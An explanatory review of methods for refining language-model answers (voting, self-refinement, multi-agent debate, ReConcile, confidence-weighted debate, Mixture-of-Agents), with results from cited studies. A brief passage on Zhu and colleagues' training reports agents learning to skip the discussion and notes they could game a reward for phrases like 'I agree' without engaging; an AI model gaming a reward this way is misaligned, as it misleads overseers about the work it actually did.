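# Multi-agent answer refinement and multi-turn execution feedback in large language models

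## What does refining an answer mean, and what should it be compared with?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Answer refinement means using more computation after the model has written a first answer, to try to get a better one. In one family of techniques, models discuss several answers, merge them or vote on them. In the other, which applies to computer programs, a machine runs the code the model wrote, and the model receives the output and error messages and tries again. In their basic form, neither family changes the model, and both use several times as much computation as asking once. A method that uses twenty times the computation ought to beat a single answer, so much of the debate in this field is about how refinement compares with other ways of using the same computation.

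### Why one model gives many answers

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Always picking the most likely token gives nearly the same text every time. Most systems instead sample the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it follows the model's own probabilities, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common. One unusual early token can change the rest of the solution, so a model that gets the same question five times may well return three different answers.

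Written reasoning adds to the variety. With a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, for example "three cars are in the lot, two more arrive, 3 + 2 = 5, so the answer is 5." In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 such chains per question and kept the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They called this self-consistency, but a plainer name is voting. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Those scores are now dated, but voting is still the simple method that more elaborate ones have to beat.

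### Three sources of improvement

A refined answer can be better than the first one because the system made more independent attempts, because the attempts influenced one another, or because something new came in from outside, such as a test result. The main methods draw on these sources in different mixtures. (An agent, in the table, is one model instance with its own prompt and its own context, the text it can see. Several agents may be copies of one model.)

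| Method | What happens | More independent attempts | Exchange between attempts | New information from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The most frequent of several answers wins | Yes | No | No |
| Self-refinement | One model criticises and rewrites its own answer | No | Only with its own earlier answer | No |
| Debate | Agents read one another's answers and revise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aggregation | A model reads several candidates and writes a new answer | Yes | Yes | No |
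| Execution feedback | The model sees what its program did and tries again | Only if several runs go on in parallel | Only with its own earlier program | Yes |

In self-refinement, a model revises its own answer without new outside information. Typically, the model solves the problem, a second prompt asks it for specific and actionable feedback on its solution, and a third asks it to use that feedback. This could help if judging a solution is easier than producing one, but the model has to find a mistake it missed the first time. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Self-refinement used more compute than a single chain-of-thought answer and scored below that baseline's 64.3% accuracy. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive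 Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, treat self-refinement as aggregation with only one candidate solution, and found that showing the model two improved results significantly.

Gains from debate and aggregation are harder to interpret. If five agents debate and their final answer beats a single agent's, the discussion may have helped, or five attempts may be better than one. The obvious check is to compare the final answer with a vote on the answers the agents gave before they saw one another's work.

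### The arithmetic of voting

If a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability 0.6 on each independent try, a majority vote of five answers is right about 68% of the time (34.6% with exactly three correct answers, 25.9% with four and 7.8% with five). With 25 votes, the figure rises to about 85%. If the probability is 0.4 instead, voting lowers accuracy, to about 32% with five votes and 15% with 25. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as an estimate of the model's own distribution of answers. This explains both cases, because more samples improve the estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give but don't change which answer that is.

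A real test contains both easy and hard questions, so adding votes can first raise the score and then lower it. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. One answer per question gives 65%. A majority vote over three answers gives 66.2%, and over five it gives 65.4%. With more votes the score falls towards 50%, because the vote ends up right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, saw this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on several sets of multiple-choice questions and traced it to the mixture of easy and hard items.

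With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win given enough votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves this for independent agents with identical beliefs. Let K be the number of possible answers and Δ the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival. Once the number of votes N exceeds K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²). In the example, K is 8 and Δ is 0.2, so the guarantee applies only above 200 votes, though a lead that large usually shows with far fewer. Voting suits mathematics because there are many ways to be wrong, which splits the wrong votes. Wang and colleagues supposed that different correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend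 to reach different answers.

Wrong votes don't always scatter, and independence is the assumption that fails most often. Let ρ be the average correlation between the correctness of two votes: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always right or wrong together. N votes are then equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives an example with ρ = 0.3, where eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. As N grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation it never exceeds about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same ceiling through the variance of the share of correct votes. If p is the chance that one vote is right, this variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ instead of falling to zero.

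Samples from one model are independent on any single question, but across a whole test they tend to succeed and fail together because the model's chance of success is high on some questions and low on others. Using different models reduces this correlation less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance, and the more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

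Voting also needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or option letters. It doesn't suit essays or computer programs, because two equally correct ones can have hardly a line in common. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) lists this among the method's main restrictions.

### Having a right answer and choosing it

The vote may miss a correct answer that is among the samples, so researchers separately report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a programming problem that its model solved with probability 0.17 per sample. At that rate, ten samples would contain a working program about 84% of the time. For another problem in the paper, the probability was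 0.005, so even a hundred samples would contain a working program only about 39% of the time.

In practice p is unknown, and using an estimate of it in the formula gives a biased result. The usual remedy is to generate n > k samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct samples out of five, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%, whereas using 2/5 as the estimate of p gives 64%. The best temperature also depends on k. For one small model it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one and pass@k does not penalize the incorrect ones.

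On a whole test, pass@k climbs more slowly than the formula for one question suggests, because some questions have a p close to zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the share of questions still without a right answer then shrinks as a power of the number of samples, which is slower than the exponential decline for a single question.

Pass@k measures success when all k answers are tried, but programming contests penalise wrong submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) therefore evaluates its contest-solving system with n@k. The system generates k programs, submits at most n of them, and succeeds if one of those n is correct. Pass@k is the same as k@k. If each program independently has a 20% chance of being correct, 1@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 49%. 1@3 lies between them, from 20% if the system picks its submission at random to 49% if it always picks a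 correct program when there is one.

The oracle gap is the difference between how often a right answer is among the candidates and how often the method chooses it. If eight questions out of ten have a right answer among their candidates and voting finds it for six, the gap is 20 percentage points. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) drew 16 samples per problem from a small model on hard geometry. A single sample was right 24.2% of the time, and the samples included a right answer for 68.9% of problems, but a majority vote got only 33.6%. Weighting the votes with a trained checker raised this to 38.0%. Most of the loss came from problems where the right answer appeared only once or twice in 16 samples, which put it at a disadvantage in a vote. Drawing more samples did not close the gap in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues.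 Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per mathematics problem raised the share of problems with a right answer among the samples from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best practical way of choosing improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The gap probably overstates how much accuracy a better way of choosing answers would gain. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Geometry answers are harder to guess, but a correct number can still come from bad reasoning. Yue and Qu had a second model audit 195 solutions with correct answers, and it judged the derivation sound in only 12. People checked 20 of the model's verdicts and agreed with all of them.

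### What a fair comparison holds equal

Three agents that each answer once and then revise twice make nine model calls. Suppose they end up right on 70% of two-option questions where a single answer is right 60% of the time. The discussion is ten points better than a single answer, but worse than a majority vote of nine independent answers, which would be right 73% of the time. Comparing the discussion only with a single answer can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of asking nine times.

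The same problem arises with programs. Suppose one system writes ten programs and submits them all, while another makes ten runs of up to three turns each and submits the last program from each run. A turn is one attempt followed by the results of running it. Pass@10 counts ten submissions for each system, although the second may have written thirty programs. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) uses n@k for this reason. Under 10@30, the first system also writes thirty programs and submits the ten that do best on the tests it is allowed to see.

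Equal numbers of calls are only a rough kind of fairness, because calls differ in length. A comparison at matched compute gives each method the same budget, and the budget can be counted in several units:

- **Model calls** or samples, which are easy to count and ignore how long each one is.
- **Generated tokens**, the text that the models write.
- **All tokens**, which adds the text they read. Debate looks worse in this unit, because every agent reads the others' answers. Zheng and colleagues concede that the fairest comparison would count both.
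- **Arithmetic operations**, roughly two per model parameter for each token read or written. A 70-billion-parameter model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 performs about 210 trillion. This unit allows comparisons between models of different sizes.
- **Elapsed time.** Nine independent samples can run side by side, but the second round of a debate has to wait for the first.
- **Money**, which depends on the price list of the day.

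A comparison between two models can reverse depending on whether it counts attempts or money. Brown and colleagues let a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, make five attempts at each of a set of real software faults, and counted a fault as fixed if any attempt passed the project's tests. It fixed 29.6% of them for $10.80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51, using a fifth as many attempts but about five times as much money.

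### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few kinds of test:

- **School mathematics:** word problems with a single numerical answer, as in GSM8K, or the harder MATH.
- **Competition mathematics:** contest problems with short answers, such as AIME-25 and HMMT-25.
- **Multiple-choice knowledge:** exam questions across many subjects, as in MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.
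- **Multi-hop questions:** questions that need facts from two or more places, such as the birthplace of the director of a given film.
- **Competitive programming:** CodeContests, TACO and LiveCodeBench, where a program has to pass a set of tests. The model may see the results of the public tests while it works; the private ones stay hidden and decide whether the final program is correct.

The number of questions in a benchmark limits how precisely scores can be compared. AIME-25 and HMMT-25 have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points. Even with 1,000 questions, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, and many of the differences between debate and voting are smaller than that.

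## How do models debate and reconcile their answers?

Debate starts with the same independent answers that a vote would count, but the agents then read one another's work and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the form that many later versions modify. It goes like this:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own and writes out its reasoning.
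2. The software copies the other agents' responses into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each agent writes a new response, which may keep or change its answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the newest responses, for a set number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most frequent answer wins.

Under the step 2 instruction for school mathematics, the agent only has to use the other solutions "as additional information" and answer the problem again. No agent has a side to defend, so "discussion" might have been a better name than "debate". The method also differs from an older safety proposal called debate, in which AI systems take turns arguing and a person judges them.

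Du and colleagues illustrate the process with two agents working on a math problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems.

In the first round, agent 2 does this sum. Agent 1 calls the number of rubies x but subtracts the 35 in the wrong place, which gives 2(x − 35) emeralds. This leaves it no way to determine x, so it settles on 40 by trial and error and answers 225. In the second round, agent 1 adopts agent 2's figure of 140 rubies but still wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds (2 × 140 − 35 = 245), and answers 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. In the third round, agent 1 writes that it agrees with 595, without redoing the calculation.

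A vote after the first round would have been a tie, so the exchange helped here. But agent 1 may never have found its own mistake. It corrected the rubies by reading a better solution, and at the end it simply deferred.

Unlike voting, debate can also produce an answer that no model gave at first. In another example, the models are asked how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute if a forced restart interrupts it at 40%. The restart takes 20 minutes and the download then has to begin again, so the total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT first answered 120 and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's wrong solution, ChatGPT changed its answer to 160.

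### The original results

The main experiments used three GPT-3.5 agents and two rounds. Each mathematics test had 100 problems. The arithmetic problems were expressions with six numbers, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0 ± 4.7% | 77.0 ± 4.2% |
| Self-refinement | 72.1 ± 4.5% | 75.0 ± 4.3% |
| Majority vote | 69.0 ± 4.6% | 81.0 ± 3.9% |
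| Debate | 81.8 ± 2.3% | 85.0 ± 3.5% |

These scores started the field but are now of historical interest, since current models solve nearly all such problems on the first try. Most of the error margins match one standard error for 100 questions, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. On school mathematics, debate beat voting by four questions in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The 12.8-point lead in arithmetic is about two and a half times the combined standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

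However, debate used more compute than voting in this comparison. The vote counted one answer from each of the three agents, while the debate needed at least six model calls. Results have been much less favorable to debate in later tests that gave voting the same compute. On multiple-choice knowledge questions and short biographies of computer scientists, debate beat a single answer by seven to eight points, but those tests had no voting baseline.

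Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose with the number of agents, and with the number of debate rounds up to about four. They also compared two prompts, one asking agents for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" and one telling them to treat those opinions as "additional advice". Agents given the second prompt were more stubborn and took longer to agree, but the answer they agreed on was right more often. The team found the agents rather agreeable in general and suspected that this came from training that rewards responses people like.

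The debates nearly always ended in consensus, but the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

### A judge between two sides

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) built something closer to a formal debate in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted to fix a weakness of self-refinement, in which a model that has settled on an answer rarely produces a different one when asked to reflect. An affirmative debater gives its view, and a negative debater, instructed to disagree, responds with its own reasons and answer. Each debater reads everything said so far. After each round, a third agent acts as judge and ends the debate if it decides that a correct solution has emerged. If none has emerged after three rounds, the limit, the judge must extract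 an answer from the transcript.

In one example, models are asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4. If the small circle has radius r, its centre travels along a circle of radius 4r, a distance of 8πr, so it turns 8πr / 2πr = 4 times. A single model gave the tempting answer of 3, the ratio of the circumferences, both with chain of thought and with self-refinement. In the debate, the negative side pointed out the extra turn and the judge chose 4.

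On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with voting and 37.0% with the judged debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%. The choice of questions probably helped the debate. Liang and colleagues had collected problems whose intuitive answer is wrong, and GPT-3.5 alone was wrong on about three quarters of them, so a debater told to contradict the first answer would usually be contradicting a wrong one. On ordinary questions the advantage mostly disappears. In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) ran the judged debate on 100 school mathematics problems, where it scored 74.3%, compared with 73.7% for a single answer from the same model and 82.7% for voting.

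Too much disagreement can make debate less effective. When Liang and colleagues told debaters to disagree on every point, the debaters almost always did, and the results were worse than with a milder instruction. Adding debaters also lowered quality. On a Chinese-to-English translation test, an automatic quality score fell from 84.4 with two debaters to 82.9 with four, apparently because the models of the time lost track of long transcripts. The judge usually ended the debate after one round, and forcing every debate to a fixed length lowered quality.

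A model used as a judge may be biased. With GPT-4 as judge and negative debater and GPT-3.5 as affirmative debater, the judge picked GPT-4's answer 136 times and GPT-3.5's 52 times. When the debaters swapped sides, the judge still picked GPT-4's answer more often, by 120 to 77. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the judge favouring its own model. They may be right, but GPT-4 was also the better model, so an impartial judge would also have picked its answers more often.

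### Who reads whom

In Du and colleagues' version, every agent reads every other agent's responses, and most of the field has copied this. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that 72.2% of the designs connect all agents to one another, 88.7% keep the connections fixed throughout, and 86.1% pass on responses word for word. Most also use copies of a single model. The reviewers think that researchers settled on this pattern by convention, with little systematic comparison.

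In the usual layout, each of n agents reads all n responses from the previous round, including its own, so a round takes n² messages. *Exchange-of-Thought* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared this with several layouts that need fewer messages. In one, a central agent reads all n responses, and the others read only the central agent's response and their own, which takes 3n − 2 messages. In a ring, each agent reads its own last response and that of one neighbour, which takes 2n. For ten agents, the three layouts need 100, 28 and 20 messages. The ring can be slower to spread information, which can take n − 1 rounds to travel around it.

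Accuracy hardly depended on the layout. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, it was 87.2% with all agents connected to each other, 87.5% with a central agent and 87.5% in a ring. But Yin and colleagues used only three agents, and with so few the layouts are nearly the same (nine, seven and six messages, respectively). In mixed teams, the choice of central agent mattered a little, with accuracy over one point higher when GPT-4 was in the centre than when it was at the edge.

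Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, gave the idea a better test with six agents. They measured how connected a team is by its density, the number of links divided by the number possible:

D = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1))

Here |V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of two-way links. Six fully connected agents have 15 links and a density of 1. Linking each agent only to its two neighbours gives six links and a density of 2/5. Every layout started from the same first-round answers to reduce noise.

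With GPT-3.5, the sparse layout scored 66.0% on one type of algebra problem from MATH, compared with 64.0% for the full layout. Both scored 84.5% on GSM8K. The sparse layout used 41.5% fewer input tokens on MATH and 43.6% fewer on GSM8K. The token reduction is reliable, but the accuracy gain probably isn't, because each test had 100 questions and scores at the densities in between rose and fell with no clear pattern (67.5% at 4/5, 63.0% at 3/5).

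When agents read only a few others, some systems learn the best connections or adapt them during the debate. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with picking peers at random. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debated for 14 rounds, and each agent read two others per round. Across five benchmarks, a fixed ring and a learned layout both averaged 76.3%, while peers redrawn at random each round averaged 76.9%. All three used about 57,000 tokens per question.

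Stopping early made a much bigger difference. Random pairing stopped after round 3 averaged 77.3% accuracy and used 12,400 tokens, about a fifth as many as without the early stop. The accuracy differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the eleven further rounds probably did not improve accuracy.

The result broadly held for other models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Luna's accuracy fell from 58.7% after round 3 to 54.7% by round 14 of the same debates. GPT-4.1 was an exception on school mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 91.3% to 96.0% in the later rounds.

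### ReConcile: different models around one table

If all the agents are copies of one model, they share its weaknesses no matter how they are linked. ReConcile (Chen et al., 2023) has different models discuss their answers instead. Its main team consisted of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, each from a different company.

In the opening phase, each model writes an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. Up to three rounds of discussion follow. Before each round, the software gives every model a prompt with three ingredients:

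- **Grouped answers.** The prompt sorts the previous round's responses by answer and counts them, so a model reads that two agents chose one answer and one chose another, followed by their explanations.
- **Stated confidence.** Each explanation comes with the number its author gave.
- **Convincing examples.** These are solved questions with explanations written by people, which show the model what kind of argument has changed the other models' answers before.

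To find convincing examples for ChatGPT, for example, ReConcile selects four questions that ChatGPT gets wrong on its own but gets right after reading a person's explanation. Bard and Claude 2 see these four during the discussion because they may have to persuade ChatGPT. Not every dataset includes human explanations, but ReConcile can also run without them.

The discussion ends as soon as all the models agree, or when the rounds run out. The team's answer comes from a weighted vote:

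â = the answer a that maximises Σᵢ f(pᵢ) · 1[aᵢ = a]

In this formula, aᵢ is the answer of agent i and pᵢ its stated confidence. The term 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if the agent chose answer a and 0 otherwise, so each candidate answer collects the weights of its supporters. The function f turns stated confidence into voting weight. It's there because language models tend to state high confidence in nearly everything, which makes the raw numbers a poor guide. The function spreads the top of the scale apart:

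| Stated confidence p | Weight f(p) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

Suppose two agents answer "no" with confidences of 0.85 and 0.75, and a third answers "yes" with 1.0. "No" wins both a simple majority vote and a vote weighted by raw confidence (1.60 to 1.00). After recalibration, the two "no" votes are worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the "yes" vote is worth 1.0, so "yes" wins. If both "no" agents had stated a confidence of 0.9, their combined weight would have been 1.6 and "no" would have won.

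Weighting votes by confidence gives a very confident agent a lot of influence, which makes sense only if such agents are usually right. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the weighted vote scored 79.0%, a simple majority vote 77.1%, and taking the most confident agent's answer 74.7%. Chen and colleagues also compared their weights with four other sets and with the raw confidences. Scores on StrategyQA ranged from 77% to 79%, so the exact weights don't matter much there.

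Yin and colleagues calculate an agent's confidence from its behaviour rather than asking the agent to state it. Confidence is the share of rounds in which the agent gave its most frequent answer, so an agent that answered 12, 15 and 12 over three rounds gets a confidence of two thirds. Giving the agents these figures raised accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 2.9 points.

### What ReConcile gained, and from what

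ReConcile beat debates between copies of a single model on all five main benchmarks. Its largest gain was on questions about dates, where it scored 86.7% and the best single-model debate, between three copies of Claude 2, scored 75.3%. Claude 2 alone, the best member of ReConcile's team, scored 78.7%, so ReConcile's gain over it was eight points, compared with eleven over the debate. On StrategyQA, ReConcile scored 79.0%, Claude 2 alone 73.7% and the best single-model debate 71.3%.

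Chen and colleagues then removed one component at a time on StrategyQA. Replacing the three models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered the score the most, from 79.0% to 72.2%. The score was 74.5% without the convincing examples, 76.7% without grouping, and 77.7% without confidence. A plain vote among ChatGPT's own answers scored 73.3% on the same questions, so the full ReConcile method did no better than voting when it used copies of one model.

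Mixing different models didn't account for the whole gain either. Before any discussion, the weighted vote of the three models scored 74.3%, barely more than Claude 2 alone. It rose to 77.0% after one round of discussion and 79.0% after two, then levelled off. This is some of the better early evidence that discussion can help, provided the participants really differ.

To make the comparison fair, the team gave self-consistency the same average number of calls per question as ReConcile. By their count, ReConcile uses three, six or nine calls, depending on how soon the models agree. (Three models that each answer once and then discuss for three full rounds would make twelve, but few questions go that far.) ReConcile scored 1.7 to 17.4 points higher on the five benchmarks. When self-consistency got nine votes for every question, it roughly matched ReConcile on school mathematics (85.7% to 85.3%)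 but still scored lower on the other four.

But all of those votes came from ChatGPT. On the date questions, ChatGPT scored 67.7% alone and Claude 2 scored 78.7%, so much of ReConcile's large lead there may come from including Claude 2. A vote among several Claude 2 answers, or among repeated answers from all three models, would have been a stronger baseline. ReConcile's calls are also longer, because each discussion prompt contains every model's explanations and the convincing examples.

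Most of these results rest on 100 questions per benchmark. The published margin of ±1.6 points for ReConcile's 79.0% reflects only variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The choice of questions alone adds a standard error of about four points. Chen and colleagues also ran the full test sets for two benchmarks, and ReConcile still outscored the multi-agent debate baseline, 78.4% to 71.4% on StrategyQA and 84.5% to 72.4% on date understanding.

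### Confidence and diversity in 2026

ReConcile gets variety by using different models, and it gets confidence estimates by asking the models for them. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get both from copies of a single small model. The paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

Its starting point is a theoretical result from *Debate or Vote* by Choi, Zhu and Li. In their model, each agent holds a count for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability equal to its share of the counts. In each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it reads. If the agents are identical and all read one another, the answers they read favour the right option, on average, exactly as much as their own counts already do. The expected chance of being right therefore stays the same from round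 to round. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)

The two remaining ways to improve a debate are to start it with a better set of answers and to make right answers count for more than wrong ones.

To start the debate, Zhu and colleagues generate ten candidate answers and select five that include as many different answers as possible. If seven candidates are A, two are B and one is C, a random five will often leave out C, but this method always includes it. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 74% to 90% with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

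The selection also discards information about how popular each answer was. In the example, A loses most of its lead, though a popular answer is often popular because it's right. The debate then has to recover information that a majority vote would have used from the start. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the diverse start alone did worse than a majority vote with both models (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen, and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama).

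There is little evidence that diversity itself drives the gains from debate. Across 26,624 debates, the correlation between the variety of the first answers and the improvement from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Both correlations are statistically significant, but with so many debates even very weak ones would be, and the larger explains only about 0.5% of the variation in improvement. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 gave Qwen slightly fewer distinct answers and lower accuracy. The variety it did add was often in the reasoning, with the same answer appearing in Chinese or Korean.

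To break the symmetry, each agent states a confidence from 0 to 10 with its answer. In the theoretical model, an agent now adds this confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, to its counts instead of adding one. Its new chance of being right is

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q

where p is the old chance, q is the share of all the stated confidence that stands behind the right answer, and λ is the share of the new total that the old counts make up. Say agents are right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.5 when wrong. Then q is about 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.30), or 52%, and each round pulls the agents up from 40% towards it. If an agent starts with a total count of ten and reads five answers, one round brings it to about 43%. With the confidences the other way round, q would be 29% and the debate would make things worse.

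The method therefore depends on confidence being higher for right answers, and untrained models are bad at this. When a right and a wrong answer from Qwen are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence only about 58% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many questions and a reward strengthens the behaviour that scores well. For a rescaled confidence w, the reward is proportional to log w when the answer is right and to log(1 − w) when it is wrong. At w = 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 for a right answer and 2.30 for a wrong one, so a model that overstates its confidence lowers its average reward. After this training, the 58% rose to 75%.

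A second stage of training rewarded agents for correct answers and honest confidence after they had read the others' responses. As a side effect, the agents learned to ignore the discussion and print only a final answer. The researchers countered this with an extra reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". This at least makes the agents mention one another, though a model can write "I agree" without having considered the other responses.

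The tests used five agents and five rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a majority vote, an ordinary debate, and a debate with both the diverse start and the trained confidence.

| Benchmark | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Qwen: both changes | Llama: vote | Llama: debate | Llama: both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
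| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.8 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 76.2 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 76.4 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.5 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 85.4 |

Ordinary debate did worse than the vote in nine of the twelve comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. With both changes, debate beat the vote in all twelve, by 0.2 to 6.2 points and by about two on average. The agents were not trained on GPQA or ARC-Challenge, so the gains there suggest that what they learned applies beyond the training questions.

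Some of the improvement comes from training, which the vote didn't have. To separate this effect from that of confidence, Zhu and colleagues trained another version to pick the best answer after a diverse start, without rewarding confidence. The version with confidence beat it in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by about 1.4 points on average over all twelve. Confidence therefore seems to help beyond the effect of training alone, at least in models of this size.

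The full method used far more compute than the majority vote. It generates ten candidates and then five revisions in each of four further rounds, for a total of thirty responses per question, while the majority vote used five. Each revision also takes the previous round's responses as input.

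## How do models combine several answers into one?

In a debate, each agent revises its own answer, whereas in aggregation one model reads all the candidate answers and writes a new one. The candidates don't have to match, so unlike voting, aggregation also works for essays and computer programs.

Voting, ranking and judging all choose one of the existing candidates, so they fail when every candidate is wrong. A model that writes a new answer can in principle combine correct steps from different flawed solutions, but it can also add mistakes that no candidate had.

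When an aggregator succeeds, it is hard to tell why. Suppose a model reads four solutions to a mathematics problem and then answers correctly. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out that the model may have picked a correct candidate, combined useful steps from several flawed ones, or ignored them all and solved the problem again. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the paper calls for a control in which the model sees no candidates. The aggregating model's plain answer to the problem is a rough version of that control.

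### Mixture-of-Agents

The best-known aggregation method comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. It arranges models in layers. The standard version has three:

1. Six different models, the proposers, answer the user's request independently.
2. The same six models each read the request and all six answers from the first layer, and each writes a new answer.
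3. One model, the aggregator, reads the request and the six newer answers, and writes the reply that the user sees.

This takes 13 model calls, and the user sees nothing until the last one begins. No model needs extra training because the method relies only on prompting. From the second layer on, the prompt asks the model to "critically evaluate" the responses, warns that some may be biased or wrong, and asks for one refined, accurate reply that doesn't simply copy them.

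In one example, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". One proposer describes its blend of rock, pop and Latin music, another explains that it was a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Carlos Santana, and a third mentions its 12 weeks at the top of the US chart. The aggregator's reply contains all three points. A GPT-4 judge gave this reply a preference score of 0.99, compared with 0.35 for the answer the aggregator wrote on its own. But the proposal that mentioned the chart run also scored 0.99, so choosing it unchanged would have scored just as well.

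In 2024, Mixture-of-Agents with six open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while GPT-4o, which led the ranking at the time, scored 57.5%. The benchmark consists of 805 typical user instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is an estimated win rate, adjusted for length because model judges tend to favour long answers. All of these models are now outdated.

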